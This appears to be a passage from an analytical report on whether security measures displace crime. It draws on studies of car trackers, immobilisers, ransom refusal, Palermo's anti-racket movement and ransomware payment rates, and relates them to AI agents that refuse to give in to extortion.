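The closest parallel to protecting some AI systems is fitting a security device to some cars or homes but not to similar ones. A thief who encounters the device can switch to a similar car or home without it, and researchers can check whether thieves do this.

Researchers can't just compare owners who bought protection with owners who didn't, because people at high risk tend to buy more of it. Vollaard and van Ours (2011) point out in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* that most studies find more burglary in homes with alarms than in homes without. Better evidence comes from cases where a law or a business deal decided who got the protection.

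### A hidden tracker in American cars

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows it is there, so thieves are as likely to take a car with LoJack as one without. Ayres and Levitt (1998) reasoned in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that if theft fell after LoJack reached a city, the fall must have benefited all car owners, not just LoJack's customers.

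*Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on Ayres and Levitt's study, describes data from 57 large American cities between 1981 and 1994. LoJack needed an agreement with the local police, so it entered one market at a time, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt looked for displacement to the rest of each state and to other crimes. Car theft fell sharply in the central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes hardly changed. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives their estimate that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year.

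That is a very large effect for a device that only about 2% of cars had five years after it entered a market. One explanation is that much car theft was a business. "Chop shops" take in stolen cars and sell the parts, and a single LoJack can lead the police to the whole operation. According to the slides, if 3% of cars have LoJack, a chop shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with the device, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

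The size of the effect also calls for caution, because LoJack did not enter cities at random. The cities it served had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 people, compared with 12 across the whole sample, and unusually high crime rates often fall without any intervention. After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles, but these figures include the effects of everything else that changed in those cities. Car theft also fell outside the central cities, so thieves probably did not move to the suburbs, but this is weaker evidence that they did not move to another state.

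### The same tracker, advertised, in Mexico

Mexican thieves knew much more than American thieves about which cars had LoJack. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied a deal under which Ford fitted the device to new cars of nine models, but only in four states, which contained Mexico City and Guadalajara. Ford's dealers advertised this in the local media. The transmitter was as well hidden as in the United States, but anyone could recognise the model.

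The study used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 and compared each group of cars with its own past, because displaced thefts would have distorted a comparison with unprotected cars. The theft risk of protected cars fell by 48%, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, from 42. Therefore, about 18% of the avoided thefts (22 ÷ 119) were displaced.

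The increase was largest in the states nearest to the scheme, where the theft risk for those models rose by 156%. These states were up to 320 kilometres away, so an evaluator who checked only the surrounding streets would have missed the displacement. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes it to the trade in stolen parts. Someone repairing a Ford Windstar needs parts from another Windstar, so thieves who could no longer safely take one in Guadalajara had a reason to look for one in the next state.

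However, the figure of 0.18 covers only one of the places the thefts could have gone. Thieves could also have switched to other models in the same four states, or to other crimes. The study's best estimate is that thefts of those other models fell by 298 a year, but the margin of error runs from about 760 fewer to about 165 more, and an increase of 165 would have cancelled out the whole gain. The data on other crimes are weaker still. Convictions for kidnapping and drug offences did not clearly change, while theft convictions rose by about 10%. The police may have caught more car thieves, or car thieves may have started stealing other things. With only 28 observations, the increase could also be chance.

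The main assumption behind these estimates is that nothing else affected thefts of the LoJack models when the scheme began. When Gonzalez-Navarro instead used the most distant states as a comparison group, the estimated fall in thefts of protected cars was 43% and the estimate of displacement stayed the same.

After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves could still recognise the models, but they couldn't tell which cars had a working subscription. The theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second. So a recognisable group may not need complete coverage to deter thieves, although some thieves may not have known that subscriptions lapsed.

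Ford ended the scheme in 2006. It had hoped the protection would help it sell more cars, but the protected models did not gain market share. Ford's customers apparently did not value the protection enough to change which car they bought, even though owners in theory have good reason to pay for visible protection that sends thieves elsewhere.

### New cars and old cars

A rule that covers only new cars leaves thieves a large stock of old ones. Britain required steering-column locks, which stop a thief from steering a car without its key, only on new cars, while West Germany required them on all cars, including those already on the road. Vollaard and van Ours cite a 1976 study by Pat Mayhew and colleagues as evidence that the locks moved theft to less-protected cars. In West Germany, where thieves had no cars without locks to turn to, car theft fell. The contrast suggests that coverage matters,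 but the two countries introduced their rules about a decade apart. Vollaard and van Ours describe the research on these rules as descriptive, and it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the share of thefts displaced.

The electronic engine immobiliser provides a better test. It prevents the engine from starting without the right key, which ended hot-wiring, then a common way to steal a car. The European Union required it in all new cars from October 1998. Manufacturers introduced it to different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so researchers could separate its effect from the general trend. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) did this for 24 models in the Netherlands, using data on thefts from 1995 to 2008. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), concludes that the device reduced car theft by 40% after allowing for displacement to cars without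 it.

The working paper reports a theft risk 72% lower for protected cars and 26% higher for older cars once protected ones were on sale, and it subtracts the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46%. These percentages are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls. If an unprotected car's risk was 100 before immobilisers arrived, the paper's estimates imply a risk of about 130 afterwards, and about 63 for a protected car.

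The effect on total theft therefore depends on how many cars have the device. If half of them do, the average risk is about 97, hardly lower than before. If nine in ten do, roughly the share the Netherlands had reached by 2010, the average is about 70. A single net figure doesn't show this difference, and it may be too favourable for the early years, when most cars were still unprotected. But the rise in risk for older cars is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from roughly zero to about two thirds.

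Thieves could not see an immobiliser, but they could often guess from a car's age or model whether it had one. Dutch number plates reveal a car's approximate age, and some models were replaced around the time immobilisers became standard. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had one as standard and was replaced by the 206 in 1998. Cars built just before their model got immobilisers seem to have been stolen less often than older ones, possibly because they looked the same as protected cars. The data do not include the earlier theft rate of those cars, so this evidence is only suggestive.

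The device worked least well against the thieves who most resemble professional extortionists. By the paper's estimates, it cut theft risk by about half for the two cheapest classes of car but by only 15% to 29% for the rest. Police investigators thought that joyriders gave up easily, while professionals who stole expensive cars for resale or parts were harder to deter.

Some thieves instead stole keys from showrooms, from jackets in restaurants and changing rooms, and from owners' homes. Carjacking remained very rare in the Netherlands, and anecdotal evidence suggests that only a minority of thieves changed their methods. Thieves took about ten years to learn to start a car without its original key by reprogramming its electronics. The theft figures include cars taken with stolen keys, so the estimated reduction already accounts for key theft. But the figures count a car taken after a break-in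 the same as one taken from the street, even though a burglar in the house is much more frightening for the owner. The harm per theft could therefore have increased even if the number of thefts stayed the same or fell.

LoJack leaves less room for this kind of switch because it tracks the car no matter how the thief got the keys. More than half of Mexico's vehicle thefts already happened at gunpoint, and the scheme still worked.

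### Doors and windows in new Dutch homes

Since 1999, the Netherlands has granted permits for new homes only if their accessible doors and windows meet a burglary-resistance standard. Homes take about two years to complete, so Vollaard and van Ours treated those finished from 2001 onwards as protected and compared them with homes finished between 1993 and 2000. In surveys of almost 10,000 households, the annual risk of burglary fell from about 1.1% to 0.8%, a reduction of 26%.

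Burglars apparently kept trying. When Vollaard and van Ours counted attempted burglaries as well as successful ones, the total hardly changed, from 4.3% of households over two years to 4.1%, so failed attempts must have become more common. Burglars evidently could not tell from outside which windows would hold, and they lost little by finding out at the window.

It is harder to establish whether burglars then went to older homes. The researchers used data on more than 57,000 households to test whether older homes suffered more burglary where a larger share of nearby homes was new. They found no clear effect, but the test was so imprecise that it would probably have missed one even if every prevented burglary had moved to an older home in the same municipality. In a municipality with 1,000 new homes and 9,000 older ones, the study's estimates imply that the rule would prevent between five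 and six burglaries in the new homes over two years. They also imply about eight extra burglaries in the older homes, with a margin of error from 21 fewer to 36 more.

The test for homes in the same neighbourhood is more informative. With the same mix of new and old homes, it implies about ten fewer burglaries in the older homes, with a margin from 26 fewer to five more. Complete displacement to the immediate area therefore looks unlikely. One reason may be that Dutch developers build about 95% of homes in batches of 20 or more, so the house next door is usually protected too.

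Burglars could also have turned to other property. The rule did not cover garages, where many Dutch people keep their bicycles. For every 1,000 protected homes, the study's estimates imply about three fewer burglaries a year, but three more bicycle thefts and three more thefts from cars. Both increases could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the number of crimes did not fall, but the displacement was probably benign, since losing a bicycle is usually less distressing than having a burglar in the house.

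The estimate of the main effect also has weaknesses. More of the newer homes belonged to a voluntary security scheme, though leaving those homes out changed the estimate little. Comparing only homes built within a few years of the change gave broadly similar estimates, but there were too few burglaries for them to be statistically significant.

### Visibility and coverage

| Protection | What it covered | Could thieves tell? | Displacement |
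|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack, United States | About 2% of cars after five years | No | None found; theft of unprotected cars also fell |
| LoJack, Mexico | Nine Ford models in four states | Yes, by model and state | About 18% moved to the same models in other states |
| Steering locks, Britain | New cars | Usually, by the car's age | Some theft moved to older cars |
| Steering locks, West Germany | All cars | Every car had one | No unlocked cars to move to |
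| Immobilisers, Netherlands | New cars | Often, by model and number plate | Risk rose for older cars, by an uncertain amount |
| Doors and windows, Netherlands | New homes | Not reliably | No clear displacement, but weak tests |

The two LoJack studies come closest to isolating the effect of visibility, because they covered the same device but found opposite effects on unprotected cars. Thieves in the United States could not identify protected cars and stole fewer cars of every kind, while thieves in Mexico could identify them and stole more of the same models elsewhere. The countries differed in other ways, including how well the police worked and who bought the device, so visibility is the most likely explanation but is not proven. *Alarming Behavior*, a doctoral thesis on burglar alarms, also finds that visible protection diverts some burglars to homes without it, though it argues that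 alarms probably do more good than harm overall.

Hiding protection was not enough by itself to deter burglars, who kept trying the Dutch windows even though these were about as hard to identify as a LoJack. A burglar who picks the wrong window wastes a few minutes, but stealing the wrong car may lead the police to the thief's business partners. Hidden protection seems to deter offenders when a mistake would have serious consequences for them, and otherwise only to frustrate them.

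Wide coverage instead reduces the number of unprotected cars that thieves can turn to. This is the most likely reason steering locks had different results in Britain and West Germany, and it explains why the benefit of immobilisers should have grown as old cars were scrapped. The transition is dangerous for anyone still unprotected, and in the Netherlands it lasted well over a decade, even though the law covered every new car.

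### Taking a car and making a target pay

Unlike a car thief, an extortionist gets nothing unless the target gives in, so protection against extortion consists of continuing to refuse under pressure. An immobiliser works just as well when the owner is terrified, but a refusal policy fails if the extortionist can frighten or persuade whoever has the power to change it.

A failed extortion attempt can also do more damage than a failed burglary. A burglar who can't open a window leaves a scratched frame, so householders benefit from the Dutch result, in which fewer burglaries succeeded but about as many were attempted. The same result would be much worse for the treasury agent's customers, because an extortionist may attack them after a refusal. LoJack reduced the number of attempts, so it is a better model for threat resistance than a stronger window.

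We also can't assume that the same shares of extortion would be displaced. Mexican thieves who supplied parts needed particular models, but extortionists can use money from anyone, so they have a wider choice of targets and displacement could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a thief can take almost any unprotected car, while many people without a known refusal policy would still refuse to pay. We can't tell from car theft which difference matters more.

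The finding about visible protection applies best to AI extortion, because it concerns how offenders choose targets, not how they profit from them. If extortionists can tell which companies' agents refuse to pay, some will probably look for the most similar target that doesn't refuse. That may be another company's agent or a person who can still authorise the payment, like the owner with the car key. The finding about coverage also applies, but full coverage would have to include the people who can pay as well as the AI agents. A rule that made every AI agent threat-resistant but left finance directors free to pay would resemble Britain's steering-lock rule more than West Germany's.

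Hidden protection would deter extortionists as it deters car thieves only if failed threats cost them a lot. In the earlier example, threatening a resistant AI cost $600, and threats stayed profitable until a third of the AIs were resistant. Protecting 2% of cars seems to have been enough to deter many American car thieves. For 2% to be enough with AIs, threatening a resistant one would have to cost the extortionist about $14,700. An agent that quietly refuses would cost the extortionist far less, but one that also helps the police trace the extortionist might cost that much, because someone who threatens dozens of companies would eventually reach such an agent, just as a busy chop shop eventually takes in a car with LoJack.

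## Refusing ransoms: kidnapping, terrorism and protection rackets

A lock protects its owner even if they would be willing to pay an extortionist, but a government facing kidnappers or a shopkeeper facing the mafia may have no protection except refusing to pay. Kidnappers who demand a ransom threaten a captive to extort money from a government, an employer or a family. If refusal pushes extortion onto other targets, we would expect kidnappers to avoid citizens of countries that never pay and look for people whose governments or employers do.

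### Do concessions encourage kidnapping?

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. The Palestinian group Black September had seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a RAND Corporation review, Jenkins (2018) traces the general policy to that one answer by Nixon. Officials at first mainly wanted to stop foreign governments from leaving negotiations to Washington, and deterrence became the main justification later.

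Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions lead to more kidnapping. They sorted countries into three groups and examined kidnappings of their citizens from 1978 to 2013. Jenkins reports how often the kidnappers won a concession:

| Captives' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
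| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Their statistical model treats the number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate. It estimates when that rate shifted and how much it rose after kidnappers won concessions. The model allows for shifts because a new war can raise the number of kidnappings for years, whatever anyone pays. Depending on the group of countries, kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period.

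The 87% figure estimates the increase that the United States and Britain avoided by refusing. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release (Horner, 2016), instead presents it as the difference between countries that negotiated and countries that did not.

The estimates have two weaknesses. Eight of the ten countries that reportedly pay also belong to the European Union group, so the results for those two groups are not independent. A militant group that captures new territory may also both win more ransoms and find more foreigners to kidnap, which would make the ransoms look like the cause of the extra kidnappings. Allowing the underlying rate to shift removes only part of this second problem.

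The study also doesn't measure displacement. It estimates how concessions affect later kidnappings within each group of countries, but doesn't track whether kidnappers who give up on Americans take Italians instead. The kidnappings that the United States and Britain avoided may have been prevented entirely or shifted to other victims.

### Who gets kidnapped and who survives

Loertscher and Milton (2015), in *Held Hostage*, a report from the US Military Academy at West Point, tested whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality. They collected 1,485 cases of Westerners kidnapped abroad between 2001 and mid-2015. If jihadist groups had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those countries' citizens should have risen faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general. Loertscher and Milton found no strong evidence of this, even for France, which the press often criticised for paying.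 But their test could easily have missed an effect, because jihadists took only 42 French captives in the whole period, about three a year, and seven of those belonged to one family kidnapped in Cameroon.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Its database of 1,185 Western hostages includes 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. These totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were in dangerous areas. If those areas contained three Americans for every French citizen, each French citizen ran nearly twice the risk, but if the numbers were equal, the Americans ran the greater risk. Loertscher and Milton note that counts of the people exposed are largely unavailable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom* likewise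 describes the evidence that kidnappers prefer Europeans to Americans as largely anecdotal.

Kidnappers often don't know whom they have caught. In 2015, gunmen in Nigeria seized an agricultural engineer from a field. When he told them he was from Argentina, they confused South America with the United States. Some kidnappings are unplanned. Algerian militants who took 32 European tourists in 2003 had apparently set out to buy weapons and decided on the way to raise the money by kidnapping.

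A country's refusal may therefore work like a hidden tracker in a car. If kidnappers can't tell Americans from other Westerners, American refusals to pay would make kidnapping any Westerner less profitable, which would protect Italians too. Italian ransoms would make it more profitable and so endanger Americans. Concessions could then encourage kidnapping, as Brandt and colleagues found, even if nationality had little effect on who was taken, as Loertscher and Milton found. The protection American refusals gave Italians would be diffusion of benefits rather than displacement, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

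Nationality matters much more after capture. In the West Point data, jihadists killed 47% of their American captives and 12% of their other Western captives. They released 16% of the Americans and 24% of the Britons, compared with 69% of the French and 81% of the Italians.

A policy of refusal can therefore reduce kidnappings and still increase the number of captives who die. Suppose kidnappers take 100 Americans under the policy and would have taken 187 without it, as the estimate of 87% implies. At the death rates above, 47 captives die under the policy, and about 22 would have died without it. This assumes that the policy caused the whole difference in death rates, which it probably didn't. Jenkins thinks jihadists' intense hostility to the United States was a major factor. With these numbers, refusal saves captives' lives only if captors would have killed more than a quarter of the 187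 without it. The calculation leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with money from ransoms.

France's experience is suggestive but hard to interpret. In 2010, after a failed rescue, it resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America counts 16 deaths of French hostages since 2001, 12 of them after that change. But some of these hostages died in rescue attempts or were killed in reprisal for them, and France still paid some ransoms.

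### Secret payments and captives valued for publicity

Public refusals sometimes conceal payments. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador in January 1971 and freed him eight months later, although the government had released no prisoners. Observers saw his release as a victory for refusal. Jenkins writes that in 2002 a British newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had bought his freedom. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting the sales to help free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, but the kidnappers took others to replace them.

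Secret payments give kidnappers who know about them less reason to believe the next refusal. They also distort the research, because researchers unaware of a payment count the case as a refusal. Such miscounting may be one reason Brandt and colleagues' data record concessions in only about a quarter of cases from the countries that reportedly pay, even though jihadists released most of their French and Italian captives.

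American policy also left families and companies free to pay. Jenkins found records of 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Unidentified kidnappers took 118 of them. Jenkins thinks most of these kidnappers were criminals who wanted cash and did not care whether it came from the government. The numbers are also small, averaging about eight a year, so chance alone could produce three in one year and 13 in another.

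Other kidnappers benefit even if nobody pays. In Horner's press release, Todd Sandler expects Americans to remain the most common victims whatever their government does, because terrorists value the publicity. The Islamic State killed hostages in public to show its conviction and attract recruits. In the earlier model, the extortionist loses an amount *c* by carrying out a threat. For such a group *c* may be negative, so taking a captive may be worthwhile even if nobody will pay a ransom.

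Extortionists who want only money should respond to refusal more readily than terrorists do. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) defines terrorism by its political objective and classifies extortion without one as ordinary crime.

### When governments refuse and companies pay

Argentina is a clearer case of displacement. Its government took a hard line against political kidnappers in the early 1970s, while foreign companies were willing to pay. Urban guerrillas began to target company executives. In 1971 they made a company distribute food in poor neighbourhoods, and in 1972 they received a cash ransom. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins says the government's refusal and the companies' willingness to pay may together have diverted kidnappers instead of deterring them.

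Refusal may not have been the only cause. Latin American guerrillas had at first worried that demanding cash would make them look like common criminals, and food for the poor was a more respectable demand. Once they got over that worry, rich companies would have been attractive targets even if the government had been willing to bargain. One kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, an amount the Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise.

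A comparison with Argentina's neighbours suggests that suppressing the kidnappers mattered more in the end than refusing their demands. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970, and later 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas had kidnapped in December 1970. Uruguay officially refused such exchanges. Despite these different policies, political kidnapping declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s as their governments brutally suppressed the groups responsible. Catching kidnappers by lawful means also seems to matter more than refusing to pay them. American families have always been free to ransom relatives kidnapped at home, but the crime became rare after the police began to catch nearly all kidnappers.

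### Freezing a family's money

Italy also tried to stop families from paying. Jenkins counts 487 ransom kidnappings by criminal gangs between 1970 and 1982. In response, the government outlawed ransom payments, banned kidnap insurance and, in some cases, froze bank accounts. A 1991 law required the assets of a victim's family to be frozen. The aim was to leave kidnappers with no families who could pay, much as West Germany's steering-lock rule left thieves with no unlocked cars.

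Ransom kidnapping became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but it had already fallen a long way from its peak in the late 1970s, so the 1991 law cannot explain most of the decline. Other possible explanations are more arrests and the growth of drug trafficking, which may have offered gangs easier money. Jenkins judges that bans on ransom in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect, though his Italian figures end nine years before the law.

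The law also gave families a reason to hide kidnappings. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) lists Italy among the countries whose laws discourage people from reporting kidnappings. A family that kept quiet could borrow from friends or use money abroad to pay the ransom before a court froze its assets. Suppose that before the law, gangs kidnap 20 people a year and families report 18. After the law, gangs kidnap 18 and families report nine. The official figures fall by half, although kidnappings fall by only a tenth.

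Fake kidnappings also make the count harder to interpret. According to Jenkins, some wealthy Italian families staged kidnappings and ransom payments to evade taxes and currency controls, and the government aimed some of its measures at this fraud. Any decline in recorded kidnappings may therefore be partly a decline in fake ones.

An asset freeze is also very hard on the family, because it takes away their means of paying after the kidnappers have taken a captive. It can deter only gangs that expect it to work. If families find ways around it, gangs may ask for an amount that relatives can raise in secret.

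### Metal detectors and changes of method

Terrorists who meet an obstacle can change their method as well as their target. The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what else changed, using quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988.

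Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. They combined it with intervention analysis, which estimates how much the numbers differ from what was expected once a policy begins. If hijackings fall below the expected number once the detectors are in use, and kidnappings rise above theirs, a general decline in terrorism cannot explain both changes.

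Enders and Sandler found that hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists barricaded themselves with hostages rose. This displacement may have been malign, because assassinations kill their victims, while most hijacked passengers survive.

The main difficulty is that several things changed in the first quarter of 1973, and quarterly data can't separate them by their timing. The detectors arrived in January, the United States and Cuba agreed in February to act against hijackers, and the US policy of refusing concessions dates from March. That policy, for example, could have affected kidnappings independently of airport security.

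HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* reports that embassy takeovers declined as the buildings became virtual fortresses and governments became less willing to meet demands. The decline strengthened the belief that refusing demands works, but here too better physical security may have been the cause.

Brandt and Sandler reported in 2010 that, over several decades, terrorists had shifted from attacking officials, whom governments had learned to protect, towards attacking private people. Studies of this kind look for lasting changes in the number of attacks on each type of victim. They can date a change without assuming when it happened, but the date alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Terrorists' aims also changed over those decades, and a group that wants to kill as many people as possible has reason to attack crowds even if officials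 are poorly guarded.

The evidence for metal detectors is still better than for most measures against terrorism. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies, including tougher laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and found the detectors most successful. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found no discernible effect from international agreements, which governments had incentives to break. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, says there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It accepts that detectors reduce hijackings, but warns that they may displace terrorism into other forms.

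### Palermo businesses that refuse to pay

Protection rackets make repeated demands on targets that cannot easily move away. In Palermo, the Sicilian mafia collects a payment called the *pizzo*. *Resisting the Extortion Racket* (Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that more than 80% of the city's firms and shops pay it. In 2004, young activists covered the city's walls with stickers saying that a people who pay the *pizzo* have no dignity. In 2006 their organisation, Addiopizzo ("farewell to *pizzo*"), published a list of more than 100 businesses that refused to pay. By May 2012 the list had about 820 entries, counting branches.

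Addiopizzo members display a sticker at the entrance, so the mafia can see who refuses to pay and customers can see whom to support. Gunnarson reports in *Changing the Game* that Addiopizzo mobilised about 10,000 citizens as well as its member firms. Public refusal can therefore bring in some revenue to compensate for the risk. Addiopizzo also offers free help to victims of extortion.

Nobody has established whether members became safer. Battisti and colleagues cite local news reports of intimidation against member firms, but also a statement that mafiosi leave members alone because an attack would attract the police, and these could both be true. A proper comparison would require knowing how often the mafia intimidates non-members, and Battisti and colleagues say a lack of data prevents this.

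In their own study of which firms join, they compared 150 member companies with 483 other Palermo companies, using a statistical model that accounts for both the firm and its district. Older firms and firms with more assets were less likely to join. Firms with more employees or better-paid staff were more likely to join (they treat higher pay as a sign of education), as were firms in more developed and better-educated districts.

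These differences make the effect of membership hard to measure. Suppose that each year the mafia attacks 5% of members and 10% of non-members. Membership might have halved the risk, but if most members come from districts where the risk was already 5%, joining made no difference. The comparison could also understate the benefit of membership if firms joined because the mafia had been putting unusual pressure on them. Battisti and colleagues suggest that firms with more to lose from arson may be less willing to join. In *Resisting to the Extortion Racket*, Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues matched members with similar firms to study whether resistance benefits firms economically. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot account for unrecorded threats or friendships with mafiosi.

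Membership doesn't prove that a firm refuses to pay, either. Firms must declare that they don't pay, but researchers can't observe whether they do, and some mafia bosses have suggested joining anti-mafia groups as a cover. Addiopizzo monitors its members and has expelled some for using membership this way, though apparently very few.

Whether non-members paid more is also unknown. Balletta and Lavezzi, in *The Economics of Extortion*, model the mafia as choosing the most profitable *pizzo* for each firm, given its size and sector. If the mafia already charges every firm the most profitable amount, losing some payers gives it no reason to charge the others more. But it also uses the *pizzo* to support its own members, and a clan with fixed expenses might raise its demands to cover a loss. Balletta and Lavezzi find that small firms already pay a larger share of their profits, so any increase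 could hit them hardest. The comparison of members and non-members covers only joint-stock companies, so it leaves out many small businesses.

### How visible, widespread and enforceable was the protection?

| Protection | Could attackers recognise it? | Who was covered? | How was it enforced? | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American refusal to concede | Policy public, but captives' nationality often unclear | The federal government | By the government, which secretly broke it | Disputed |
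| Argentine government's hard line | Yes | The government, but not companies in practice | By the government | Probably towards company executives |
| Italy's asset freeze | Yes, by law | Families whose cases the authorities knew about | By the courts, but families could evade it | Unknown |
| Airport metal detectors | Yes | Passengers at protected airports | By screening everyone | Other attacks rose |
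| Addiopizzo | Yes, by list and sticker | A minority of Palermo's businesses | By monitoring and expulsion | Unknown |

Displacement is easiest to see where attackers could recognise the protection, could not easily get around it, and still had other targets or methods. Of the cases here, metal detectors meet these conditions best and the American policy of refusing ransoms meets them worst, because kidnappers often could not identify Americans in advance and sometimes received ransoms for them anyway. The lack of clear displacement from American to European captives is therefore only weak evidence that a more visible and reliable policy would cause no displacement.

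A treasury agent's policy could be much more visible and reliable, because a company can advertise it and an agent with no authority to pay under threat can't make a secret deal. But if the finance director can still pay, the policy's coverage is as incomplete as it was in Argentina. The company could try to stop the director from paying too, but Italy's experience suggests that people whose relatives or customers are in danger will look for a way around the rule.

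Besides refusing to pay, Addiopizzo's members get support from customers and lawyers, and sometimes attention from the police. If the mafia leaves them alone because it fears the police, a sticker alone would not protect a shop in a city where the police did nothing. A company that publicises its agent's refusals could also promise to report every threat to the police.

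## Ransomware as fewer victims pay

Palermo's shopkeepers can call police who work in the same city as the mafia, but ransomware gangs attack from a distance. Most of those that target Britain operate from Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026). Ransomware victims depend more on making themselves hard to extort, and a much smaller share of them now seems to pay than a few years ago. This makes ransomware the largest recent case of extortionists facing targets who give in less often.

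### Backups and refusal

In a typical attack, a criminal gets into an organisation's network, copies valuable files and encrypts the originals so that nobody can read them without a secret key. The criminal demands cryptocurrency in return for the key. Several businesses may share the work. An initial access broker breaks into networks and sells access to them, a ransomware group supplies the software, and an "affiliate" carries out the attack. The affiliate typically keeps 80% of the ransom, according to TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*.

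An organisation that keeps backups out of the attacker's reach can restore its files without the key, so it has less reason to pay. It can also refuse even when restoring the files will cost more than the ransom, which is closer to what a threat-resistant AI would do. These cases are hard to tell apart in the data because the ransom goes unpaid in both. Unlike refusal alone, though, a backup reduces the harm the attacker can do. The treasury agent's company can back up its accounts, but backups wouldn't protect its customers if an attacker threatened their safety.

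### Payment rates and total payments

Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, possibly the lowest share ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the figure at 28.8%, down from 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. Other recent figures are similar. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which 69% of victims refused to pay, and a payment rate below 21% in cases negotiated by the security firm GuidePoint.

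The exception is the security company Proofpoint, which puts the share of victims who pay at 54% worldwide and 58% in Britain, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Coveware and GuidePoint know only about victims who hired them, and those victims had professional advice on whether to pay. Chainalysis can see payments but can only estimate how many organisations were attacked. The decline is probably real, but a fall of 35 percentage points in a single year is suspiciously steep.

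Total payments have fallen much less. The US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, counted $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, a drop of a third, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). TRM Labs puts payments in 2025 at about $850 million, the same as in 2024. Chainalysis reports a fall of 8%, from $892 million to $820 million, but it raised its 2024 figure from an initial $813 million as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, which could erase the fall.

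| Source | Latest finding | What it can't see | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | $820 million paid in 2025 | Payments to wallets it hasn't linked to ransomware | Blockchain analysis |
| TRM Labs | About $850 million paid in 2025 | Payments to wallets it hasn't linked to ransomware | Blockchain tracing |
| FinCEN, through the Atlanta Fed | $734 million paid in 2024 | Payments that nobody reported | Nothing |
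| Coveware | Just over 20% paid in the third quarter of 2026 | Victims who didn't hire it | Incident response; its owner, Veeam, sells backup software |
| Proofpoint, through SC Media | 54% of victims paid | Victims outside its data | Email security |

The typical payment is even harder to determine. Chainalysis found that the median rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Coveware's median rose by 167% in one quarter of 2026, to $400,000, while its average fell by 45%. But *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 managers whose organisations had been attacked, found that the median payment fell. Sophos, which published the survey, sells security products too.

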